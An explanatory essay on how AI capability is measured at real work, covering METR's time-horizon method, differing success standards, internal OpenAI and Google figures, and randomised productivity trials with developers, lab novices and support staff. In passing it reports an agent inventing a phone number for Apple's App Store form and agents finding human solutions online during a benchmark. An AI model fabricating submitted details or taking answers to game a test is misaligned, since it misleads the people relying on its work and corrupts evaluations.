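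In one test, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The test focused less on the programming than on the paperwork, which included security certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's questionnaires. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it within about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later.

People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a crash in the surrounding software. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it had lost track of where to find its login details. An automatic test would probably have recorded a failure at the first of these obstacles, and its makers might have concluded that the agent couldn't publish an app.

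Task suites can understate ability when the test environment gets in the system's way. Kapoor and colleagues mention CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors), limits on how often a program may contact a service, and buttons that don't respond properly. Similarly, on the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 had an automation rate of 1.7% when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it had to operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard.

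Whether such a failure should count depends on the claim being tested, as it did with the spreadsheet problems. Someone asking whether agents could soon flood the App Store with spam would want to ignore an obstacle that a person can remove in a few seconds.

A small budget can also make a system look less able than it is. The app cost about $1,000. Building and submitting it took only $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. A suite of 200 tasks at that price would cost $200,000 for each model, so makers of large suites usually allow much less per task. A test with a single task can have a budget closer to what a company would spend on something it really wanted done.

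Logs can also reveal problems behind a success. The agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for a real one, although it had asked for help with its login details. Apple accepted the app even though its sound switch did nothing, so a platform owner's approval can be a low standard. In its August 2025 study, METR discovered that the agent had sometimes found the human developer's solution online, and excluded those attempts. Counting them would have raised the score for reasons unrelated to programming.

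According to the log, the agent also cut its running costs from $35 to $3 an hour while waiting for Apple, without being told to save money. It did this by handing the status checks to smaller helper agents and shortening its notes.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of evidence has serious limits. One success shows that an agent can do a task, but not how often it would. An agent that succeeds one time in five could have succeeded in the only attempt observed. Other researchers can check a published log, but they can't repeat the run exactly, because websites and review queues change. Researchers also can't reliably rank models from a few runs, and readers may miss important events in a log millions of words long.

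Large suites and open-world evaluations therefore support different claims. A buyer comparing two systems needs to see both perform many tasks under the same conditions. Apple, which had to decide whether to prepare for apps submitted by agents, could learn a good deal from a single task.

### Why 65%, 41% and 33% are not comparable

The studies used different tasks and different models, and they also counted different things as success.

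| Study | Judge | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2026 | Project maintainers | Changes accepted, relative to human changes | About 33%, average of five models |
| Remote Labor Index, November 2026 | Evaluators acting as clients | Products at least as good as a professional's | 41.3%, best model |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | The employer | Points satisfied on a checklist | 65%, two leading models |
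| Kirgis and colleagues | Authors of the original research | Results accepted | 0 of 2 |

These standards can give very different percentages even for the same system doing the same work. Suppose a system writes five reports. An editor checks each report against a list of ten points, decides whether to accept it, and judges whether it is as good as one by an experienced writer. The figures are invented.

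| Report | Checklist points | Accepted | As good as the writer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 9 | Yes | No |
| C | 8 | Yes | No |
| D | 8 | No | No |
| E | 5 | No | No |

The system satisfies 80% of the checklist, the editor accepts 60% of the reports, and 20% are as good as the writer's. All three figures are correct. Reports C and D score the same, but C might have a few clumsy sentences while D makes a false accusation.

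A system that averages 65% on a checklist could have finished anywhere from 0% to 65% of the tasks. It could satisfy every point on 65% of the tasks and none on the rest, or it could satisfy 65% of the points on every task and finish none. In Epoch's trial, the share of tasks finished was zero by the employer's standard.

Testers can avoid this problem by requiring every essential point. Upwork did this in a test on 322 jobs that paying clients had posted and freelancers had completed. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, freelancers sorted the points for each job by importance, and a job counted as complete only if the system satisfied every critical and important one. Scoring this way brings the checklist closer to a client's decision, provided the freelancers thought of everything that would make a client refuse the work. Upwork also restricted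 the test to fixed-price jobs with a clear scope, so a high score would be weak evidence that a system can do vaguer ones.

We also can't infer how often AI work would be accepted from how often it matches a professional's. A product can lose to a professional's and still be acceptable, as in GDPval. Conversely, an AI change could be exactly as good as a human one and still have a 32% chance of rejection by METR's maintainers. The Remote Labor Index requires a product both to match the professional's and to be acceptable, so the acceptance rate alone could be higher than 41.3%.

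Even on the same scale, results depend on the level of quality required. Fortune (2026) reports on MIT research that scored AI's work, with 7 meaning minimally sufficient and 9 meaning superior. By late 2025, models reached 7 on roughly 65% of workplace tasks, but their chance of reaching 9 never exceeded 50% at any task length. A company that needs passable first drafts and one that sells polished reports could therefore reasonably make opposite decisions about using AI based on the same data.

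Human results would make scores on all of these standards easier to interpret. A model's 65% would be close to human performance if Epoch's new employees satisfied 70% of the points on their first attempt, but far below it if they satisfied 95%. METR's 47 human changes were valuable because they provided such a comparison, although they had already been reviewed and revised before the projects merged them, while the AI changes had not.

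To make the percentages comparable, researchers could have several judges assess the same work. For each product, they would record how many checklist points it met, whether the client accepted it and how it compared with a professional's. They could then estimate how often clients accept work that meets, say, nine points out of ten. They would have to repeat this for new models because the relation may change, as it did for the Center for AI Safety's judge.

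## Can a trend carry over when the level does not?

When METR replaced automatic tests with maintainers' decisions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about 8. The trend on tests might still be useful for forecasting. If stricter judging always cuts horizons to about a sixth, horizons at work grow as fast as horizons on tests but reach each length later. But if the cut gets deeper as models improve, tests also overstate the speed of progress.

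### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, using 170 tasks mostly from software engineering and machine learning. Some take a person a few seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Others take eight hours or more, such as rewriting a program that tests trades so that it runs much faster.

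Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. AI agents then try the same tasks, and a program scores the results. For each AI, METR fits the curve

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, α reflects the AI's ability and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β).

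Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long as those at 50%, which implies a slope β of about 0.6. With that slope, an AI with a one-hour horizon at 50% success would have an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes, and would succeed on 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. These times are how long the tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes much faster.

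In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Across 13 models released since 2019, the best horizon had doubled about every seven months.

### Early tests of the trend

The tasks were tidier than most software work because they required little knowledge of a larger project and a program could score every answer. Kwa and colleagues therefore looked for signs that the trend would be slower elsewhere.

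They rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task was novel, whether resources were limited and whether the environment changed. Among tasks of the same length, AI did worse on the messier ones. But success rose at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, so messiness lowered the level of success without visibly slowing the trend. Even the messiest tasks had an automatic scorer, so the comparison covers only part of the range of messiness found in office work.

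The trend was also exponential on SWE-bench Verified, with a shorter doubling time. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the people who estimated human times for that suite underestimated how long the easier problems take.

Kwa and colleagues also tested AI agents on a few issues from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix these issues as the code's maintainers did. The agents' success matched their horizons when the researchers measured task length in contractors' time. An AI with a one-hour horizon by that measure would have a horizon of 3 to 12 minutes in maintainers' time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could complete in two hours.

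Kwa and colleagues designed these checks to detect large differences in trend, so the checks could have missed a moderately slower trend in real software jobs. In METR's later study of code review, maintainers' acceptance did rise more slowly than the automatic scores.

### Why the trend is firmer than the level

In January 2026, METR published a list of the method's limits by one of the paper's main authors. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. He considered the long-run growth rate more important than any single model's horizon.

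Some errors in the human times don't affect that growth rate. Suppose a task that METR records as taking *t* hours would take an average worker *ct*ᵏ hours. The constant *c* multiplies every horizon by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the doubling time, but the exponent *k* changes it from *d* months to *d*/*k*. If METR recruited stronger engineers for harder tasks, its times for long tasks are too short and *k* is above 1. With *k* = 1.2, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would correspond to a true one of 3.0 months.

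*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such errors matter. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether METR had used stronger people on harder tasks. That possibility matters most for the longest tasks, where METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of 31 and estimated the rest.

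A steady doubling time also doesn't necessarily mean that ability is improving steadily. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If difficulty in office work levels off over a different range of task lengths, the gap between the two horizons could widen and narrow again while AI improved steadily.

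METR reports similar exponential trends in other domains, though at different levels. This is the best direct evidence that a trend can carry over when the level doesn't. But the method only works if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. On SWE-Lancer, a suite of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and AI's success. If price is a fair guide to working time, β is close to zero on SWE-Lancer, and a time horizon has little meaning there.

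### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026, the best models failed too few of METR's tasks for their 50% time horizons to be estimated precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year.

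On November 20, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month rate.

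METR also tried tasks that require judgement and give little quick feedback. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

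If a design counts only once it is useful to an expert, models could improve steadily for two years and still score zero. Repeated failures therefore don't show that judgement is improving slowly. But a doubling time can't be calculated from zero successes either, so this evidence doesn't support applying the 3.6-month doubling time to designing evaluations.

The two kinds of work might progress at different rates because developers have improved coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning. This method trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and it works best when a program can recognise success. METR points out in its January list that developers can use any automatically graded task for reinforcement learning, so test builders would need tasks more realistic than the developers' own to avoid overstating performance at work. METR also mostly builds tasks that models can't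 do yet but might manage within a year or two, which is a form of selection by outcome.

### When a gap is only a delay

Suppose an AI's horizon on tests is *G*₀ times its horizon at work. If the test horizon doubles every *d* months and the work horizon every *r* months, the ratio after *t* months is

*G*(*t*) = *G*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d* − *t*/*r*).

The ratio stays constant only if *r* = *d*. In that case, the work horizon reaches today's test horizon after *d* log₂ *G*₀ months.

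If the doubling time is 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap means a delay of about 18 months, because 33 is about five doublings. If the best system today has a horizon of 33 hours on tests and one hour at work, the best system in 18 months should have a horizon of 33 hours at work. With a doubling time of seven months, the same gap would mean a delay of almost three years.

If the work horizon instead doubles only every 7.2 months, it would take about 36 months to reach 33 hours, twice as long as before. After one year, the gap would have grown from a factor of 33 to about 105, and it would keep growing. If a forecaster added 18 months to the test trend, the forecast's error would grow each year.

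So a forecaster can't work out how long the delay will be from a single measurement of the gap. The forecaster needs at least two measurements, made at different times with the same definitions of a task, its length and success.

### What OpenAI and Google report about their own work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measured how often coding agents completed the tasks the company's researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged each outcome, and OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

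The measurement leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%. A change in the share of unclear tasks could look like a change in ability.

OpenAI published a second report in November with an updated method, so the two reports don't form a single series. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

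| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of jobs that involved writing code to run and serve models. The average rates in the table therefore depend partly on which kinds of work researchers delegated.

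Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says people remain involved even where parts of it are becoming automated. This could be because agents can work alone only on short tasks, or because they can handle long ones but progress is limited by computing power or by how quickly people decide what to try next.

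### Are the gaps really 33 and 41?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared horizons inside OpenAI and Google with horizons on METR's tests. He took OpenAI's internal figures from its November report and Google's from the Gemini 4 Argon model card. He estimated the test horizons by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's units. At 80% success, the test horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

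These ratios compare a company's internal results with the test horizon for the same model. Naam also compares those results with the 80% horizon of the best model available on September 1, which he puts at 26.7 hours. The ratios then rise to 133 and 177, about four times larger, because the results and the horizon come from different models. The smaller ratios are therefore the relevant ones for whether a system's test results carry over to work.

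Naam in effect puts the internal 80% horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google (26.7 hours divided by 133 and 177). We can roughly check the OpenAI figure by placing each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's curve through the two October rates. The curve reaches 80% at about 16 minutes, so Naam's 12 is reasonable, but both figures depend on extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in the table.

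The two sources may also define task length differently. OpenAI describes it as the time a person would need, without saying how well that person knows the project. If OpenAI means its own researchers, its estimates could be several times shorter than METR's times for outsiders. Applying the 5- to 18-fold ratio from METR's own code would shrink the 33-fold gap to between about 2-fold and 7-fold. That ratio comes from a handful of issues in one organisation's code, but it is large enough to account for most of the gap.

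Some of the researchers' tasks may also be impossible, which is one of the objections Naam answers. People had completed every task in the 2025 suite at least once, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix an experiment that can't work. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With β at 0.6, that alone makes the 80% horizon five times shorter. If 20% were impossible, even an agent that never failed on the others would have no 80% horizon beyond the shortest tasks. The 50% horizon would be much less sensitive to impossible tasks.

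Another difference is that METR's agents work without human help, so the closest match in OpenAI's data is tasks completed without intervention. But a researcher may step in to save time even when the agent would have succeeded alone. OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes because the intern works under human direction and OpenAI specifies no success rate for it.

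The gap between tests and work is probably real, because maintainers and employers also found AI's work worse than its automatic scores suggested. But the gap could easily be a factor of 5 instead of 33. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would mean a delay of about 8 months instead of 18.

### Is the gap growing?

Differences in context or in the share of impossible tasks would mostly shorten all of OpenAI's horizons by a similar factor. They are good objections to the figure of 33, but not to Naam's more important claim that the gap is growing. He bases that claim on OpenAI's 80% horizon, which he says grew far more slowly from June to October than the test trend implies.

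Whether the October and March rates support him depends on how one draws the curves. METR originally gave each AI its own slope β. A fit with one shared slope for both months comes within 1.5 percentage points of all four rates in the table, and the two methods give very different growth:

| Fit | 50% horizon, March to October | 80% horizon, March to October |
|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes | 51 to 133 minutes | 13 to 16 minutes |
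| Shared slope | 37 to 150 minutes | 7 to 28 minutes |

With separate slopes, the 80% horizon doubles about every 19 months and the gap is growing fast. With a shared slope, both horizons double about every 3.5 months, almost exactly METR's rate, and the gap isn't growing.

The separate fits make the 80% horizon look stagnant partly because agents improved so much on the longest tasks. That improvement flattens the October curve, which pushes its 80% point towards shorter tasks. METR warns in its January list that better results on hard tasks can lower an AI's estimated 80% horizon, because a curve with two parameters can't fit both ends separately. On METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared slope predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. This favours the shared slope for OpenAI's data too, though work inside a company may behave differently from a test suite.

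Neither fit corrects for changes in what researchers delegate. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that such changes may have affected its figures. The agents improved more than the rates suggest if researchers gave them harder tasks of the same length in October, and less if researchers had learned which tasks suit an agent. The AI classifier could also have become more lenient towards newer models' work, as the Center for AI Safety's judge did with freelance projects.

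OpenAI could remove most of these doubts by keeping a random sample of March's tasks and giving them to each new agent, with the code restored to its state at the time and people judging the results. Any change in the rates would then come from the agents.

The choice of fit greatly affects forecasts. Suppose a company wants to know when agents will succeed without help on 80% of tasks that take a person a full working day. Extending the trend from October 2026 gives a date about 14 months later with the shared slope and about seven and a half years later with separate slopes. Results on short tasks would help decide between the two fits. For 15-minute tasks in March, the shared slope implies a 68% success rate and the separate slopes imply 77%.

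## What changes when people work with the AI system?

A time horizon describes what an agent can finish alone, but most firms give the system to their staff and want to know how much more the staff will get done. That depends on the system's success rate, but also on how fast people work without it, how long they spend checking its output and which tasks they use it for.

### How one score can lead to different effects

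Suppose a system produces a usable draft on 40% of a firm's tasks. A worker spends 10 minutes writing the request and waiting, then 20 minutes checking the draft. If it is unusable, she does the task herself. On average she needs

30 + 0.6*H*

minutes, where *H* is how long the task takes her without AI.

A newcomer who would need 120 minutes without AI needs 102 with it, a saving of 15%. An experienced colleague who would need 60 minutes without AI needs 66 with it, 10% more. The system saves time only for people who would otherwise take more than 75 minutes.

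The experienced colleague can save time by choosing which tasks to give the system. Suppose its overall score is still 40%, but it succeeds on 70% of one half of the tasks and 10% of the other half, and she can tell the two halves apart. If she uses it only on the first half, those tasks take her 48 minutes on average. The rest still take 60 minutes, so her overall average is 54 minutes, 10% less than without AI. If she instead trusted every draft without checking it, she would spend 10 minutes per task, but 60% of her work would be unusable.

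### METR's first trial with developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's randomised trial of how AI affects real programming work. The 16 participants had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each of them listed real tasks that needed doing, and for nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Listing the tasks first matters because AI can increase the number of lines written or changes submitted without anyone getting more done.

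The developers worked between February and June 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

The developers generally had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel faster.

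Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and reading the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also slowed down more on tasks they knew well, as one would expect if AI saves little time for people who are already fast. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about such subgroups.

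Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution on its own on several of the same projects. A system can therefore do much of a task by itself and still slow down an expert who uses it.

Becker and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment that found a 56% speed-up. The programmers in that experiment wrote a simple web server from scratch, and the models' training data probably included many similar programs. Both results can be right, because the tasks and the programmers' familiarity with the code differed.

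### Why the later trial is hard to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The second trial's results suggest that AI now saves time, although both intervals include zero. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut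 the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

These refusals make AI look less helpful than it is, because the trial lost the developers who expected the most from AI and the tasks they expected it to help with most. One participant told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine others that take two hours each with or without AI. Together, the ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 47%. If he submits only the nine ordinary tasks, the trial shows no saving.

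Randomisation can't fix this, because it only makes the comparison fair for the tasks that developers submit. In transportability terms, the trial lacks overlap with their ordinary work. The first trial may have had the same problem to a lesser degree. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. Across all the developers' work, the slowdown may therefore have been smaller than 19%, or AI may have saved time.

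The comparison between the submitted tasks has a different problem. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers give up on the longest tasks when they have to work without AI, the tasks they do finish are unusually short, which again makes AI look less helpful than it is. Developers who ran AI agents also struggled to say how long each task had taken, because they often worked on something else while they waited. This could bias the result in either direction, depending on whether they counted the waiting time.

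METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, and that its estimates probably understate the benefit. It adds the refusals seem to involve a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. Sampling error could still have made the time savings look larger than they were.

Even a perfect measurement of time saved would not show what the savings are worth. Without AI, the developer might never have started his 20-hour task. If so, he valued the finished task at less than 20 hours of work. In a survey published in May 2026, METR therefore asked about speed and value separately. It defined speed as the raw difference in how long tasks take, and value as what respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

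### Giving everyone the same task

Researchers can stop developers from holding back tasks by choosing the task for them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot, published in November, in which every participant tried to speed up the same program. The program gives an existing AI model extra training, called fine-tuning. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours of active working time.

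People working with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people working with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in 8 hours. METR describes this as a 1.8-fold speed-up.

In this design nobody has to work without AI, so keen users have less reason to avoid the trial. All the results are also on one scale, and researchers can repeat the trial with each new model. But the 1.8 figure compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. We also can't combine it with the 18% saving in the earlier trial to get AI's total effect on developers, because the trials had different people and tasks.

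A single task is also limited evidence for a claim about research. A person or an AI can change a program and quickly find out whether the change helped by measuring the running time. It is harder to check quickly whether someone chose the right experiment to run, and the newer model might save less time on that kind of work.

People can also save a lot of time while improving the result only slightly. Suppose a program starts out taking 60 minutes to run, and people with the older model get it down to 20 minutes after eight hours of work. People with the newer model might reach 20 minutes after 4.4 hours and then get stuck at 19. They would be 1.8 times as fast by METR's measure, but after eight hours their program would take only 5% less time to run.

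### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Language models do better than experts on several written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, so people worry that the models could help beginners do dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the models help beginners with practical laboratory tasks.

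In one trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks without human guidance. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed a core sequence of three tasks, the trial's main outcome.

So few people completed the sequence that even if AI had doubled the odds of completing it, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the benefit. They later combined all five tasks in the study and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large average benefit than against a modest one.

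Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of beginners would complete the sequence with AI and 12% without it. They overestimated both how easy the work would be and how much AI would help.

The written tests may mislead partly because experts write the questions in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. People who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check, so it is unclear whether more practice with AI would have helped.

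Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without AI became more confident that it would have helped. METR's developers did not become less convinced, possibly because a developer never sees how long the same task would have taken without AI, whereas a failed laboratory task is hard to overlook.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and newer models or more skilled users could achieve more.

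### Who gains in customer support

Beginners benefited much more clearly in *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 customer-support staff at a large software company. An AI assistant followed chats with customers and suggested replies, which staff could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced it gradually, so the researchers could compare staff who already had it with staff who didn't.

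The assistant helped staff resolve 15% more problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced staff. The most skilled became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

Another company could make a rough forecast by reweighting these figures to match its own staff. If newcomers gain 30%, experienced staff gain nothing, and both groups resolve the same number of problems per person without AI, a company where a tenth of the staff are newcomers would gain only 3%.

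AI does not always help the least skilled most. In the Sierra Leone trial of AI tutoring, the stronger students gained more. In customer support, AI may help newcomers most because a suggested reply is nearly the finished product, and they can just send it. In a laboratory, a beginner who gets good instructions still has to carry them out by hand.

The support staff also seem to have learned from the assistant. When it broke down, they still worked faster than they had before the company introduced it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. A trial lasting a single day would miss this kind of benefit.

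The most skilled staff followed the AI's suggestions more over time, even though doing so slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. People can also trust AI too little. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a reviewer working alone gets 80 right. Given the system's answers, she corrects four of its ten mistakes but changes nine correct answers to wrong ones. Together they get 85 right, which is five more than she gets alone but five fewer than the system gets alone.

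Such results seem common. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. A firm that knows how well each performs alone therefore can't assume that the combination will outperform both.

Because the software company didn't choose at random which staff got its assistant, other changes at the company could explain part of the gain. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, did assign an AI assistant to support staff at random. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that staff who had it identified customers' problems faster, finished chats sooner and got better ratings. The study also suggests that a company that counts only resolved problems can miss an important part of the benefit.

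### What a trial has to report

The effect of AI depends on much besides the model, so a percentage alone is of little use to another employer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state which people, tasks, organisations and AI systems their findings are meant to cover, and what further evidence would justify applying them more widely. The trials with developers and laboratory beginners show why these details matter.

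| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| People's skill and experience with AI | 93% of the developers in METR's first trial had used tools like ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor |
| The tasks and how researchers chose them | METR asked for tasks of at most two hours, and developers split up longer ones |
| The AI version and any updates | The laboratory group with AI gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended |
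| The setting | The projects in METR's first trial averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards |
| What the comparison group could use | Four of the 76 people in the laboratory's internet-only group admitted occasional use of AI |

Keeping the comparison group from using AI will probably become harder as more people use it. If members of that group secretly use AI, the difference between the groups shrinks, and so does the measured effect. The benefits can also spread between colleagues. If a support worker with an AI assistant teaches a good reply to a colleague without one, the colleague improves too, and the assistant appears less effective. Researchers can reduce this spread by assigning whole teams to work either with the assistant or without it.

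The guidelines also set a stricter significance threshold for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. METR's 19% slowdown doesn't meet it, because the confidence interval implies a p-value of roughly 0.03. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. A larger trial in early 2025 could have given a firmer answer, but a trial run now would measure the effect of newer models on developers who have grown used to working with AI.

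## When does success on tasks amount to doing the occupation?

METR's trials measured how AI changes the time developers need for particular tasks. The effect on a whole occupation also depends on how its tasks fit together. An error in one task may spoil the others, and people may use the time they save on one task to do another.

### When one error spoils the result

Suppose closing a firm's books at the end of the month takes ten linked steps, and a mistake in any of them makes the accounts wrong. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will score about 95% on a test that grades the steps separately, but it will get all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

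Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model fits work in which later steps build on earlier ones, such as preparing a tax return.

The answer changes if the errors aren't independent. If they all fell in the same months, perhaps because the records were messy, the system would get 95% of the closes right. If no two errors fell in the same month, it would get only 50% right. A firm therefore needs results for complete jobs as well as for steps.

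Catching and retrying errors can help a lot. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, a check catches a share *c* of the errors, and the system gets one more attempt whenever the check catches one. Each step then ends up right with probability

*p* + (1 − *p*)*cp*.

With *p* at 95%, catching half the errors and retrying those tasks raises the success rate for the whole close from 60% to 77%, and catching 90% of them raises it to 93%. This assumes the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Retrying helps less if a system tends to fail on the same tasks each time, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in FinancialAuditBench. Retrying also can't undo an error that has already reached the tax office.

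### When tasks are separate

In work like customer support, one bad answer usually doesn't spoil the next, so we can add up hours instead of multiplying probabilities. Suppose AI takes over tasks that fill 60% of working hours, and checking its work takes 6% of the original hours. People then need 40% + 6% = 46% of the original hours to produce the same amount, so output per hour rises by a factor of 1/0.46, or about 2.2. Even if checking took no time, people would still have to do the other 40% of the work, so the factor couldn't exceed 2.5.

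A firm with 100 such workers could produce the same amount with 46 of them, or keep all 100 busy if customers wanted 2.2 times as much. Pay depends partly on which tasks remain. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes software that takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping. The remaining work requires more skill, so wages may rise even as employment falls. If AI took over the hardest part of a job instead, more people could do the rest, and employment might rise while wages fell.

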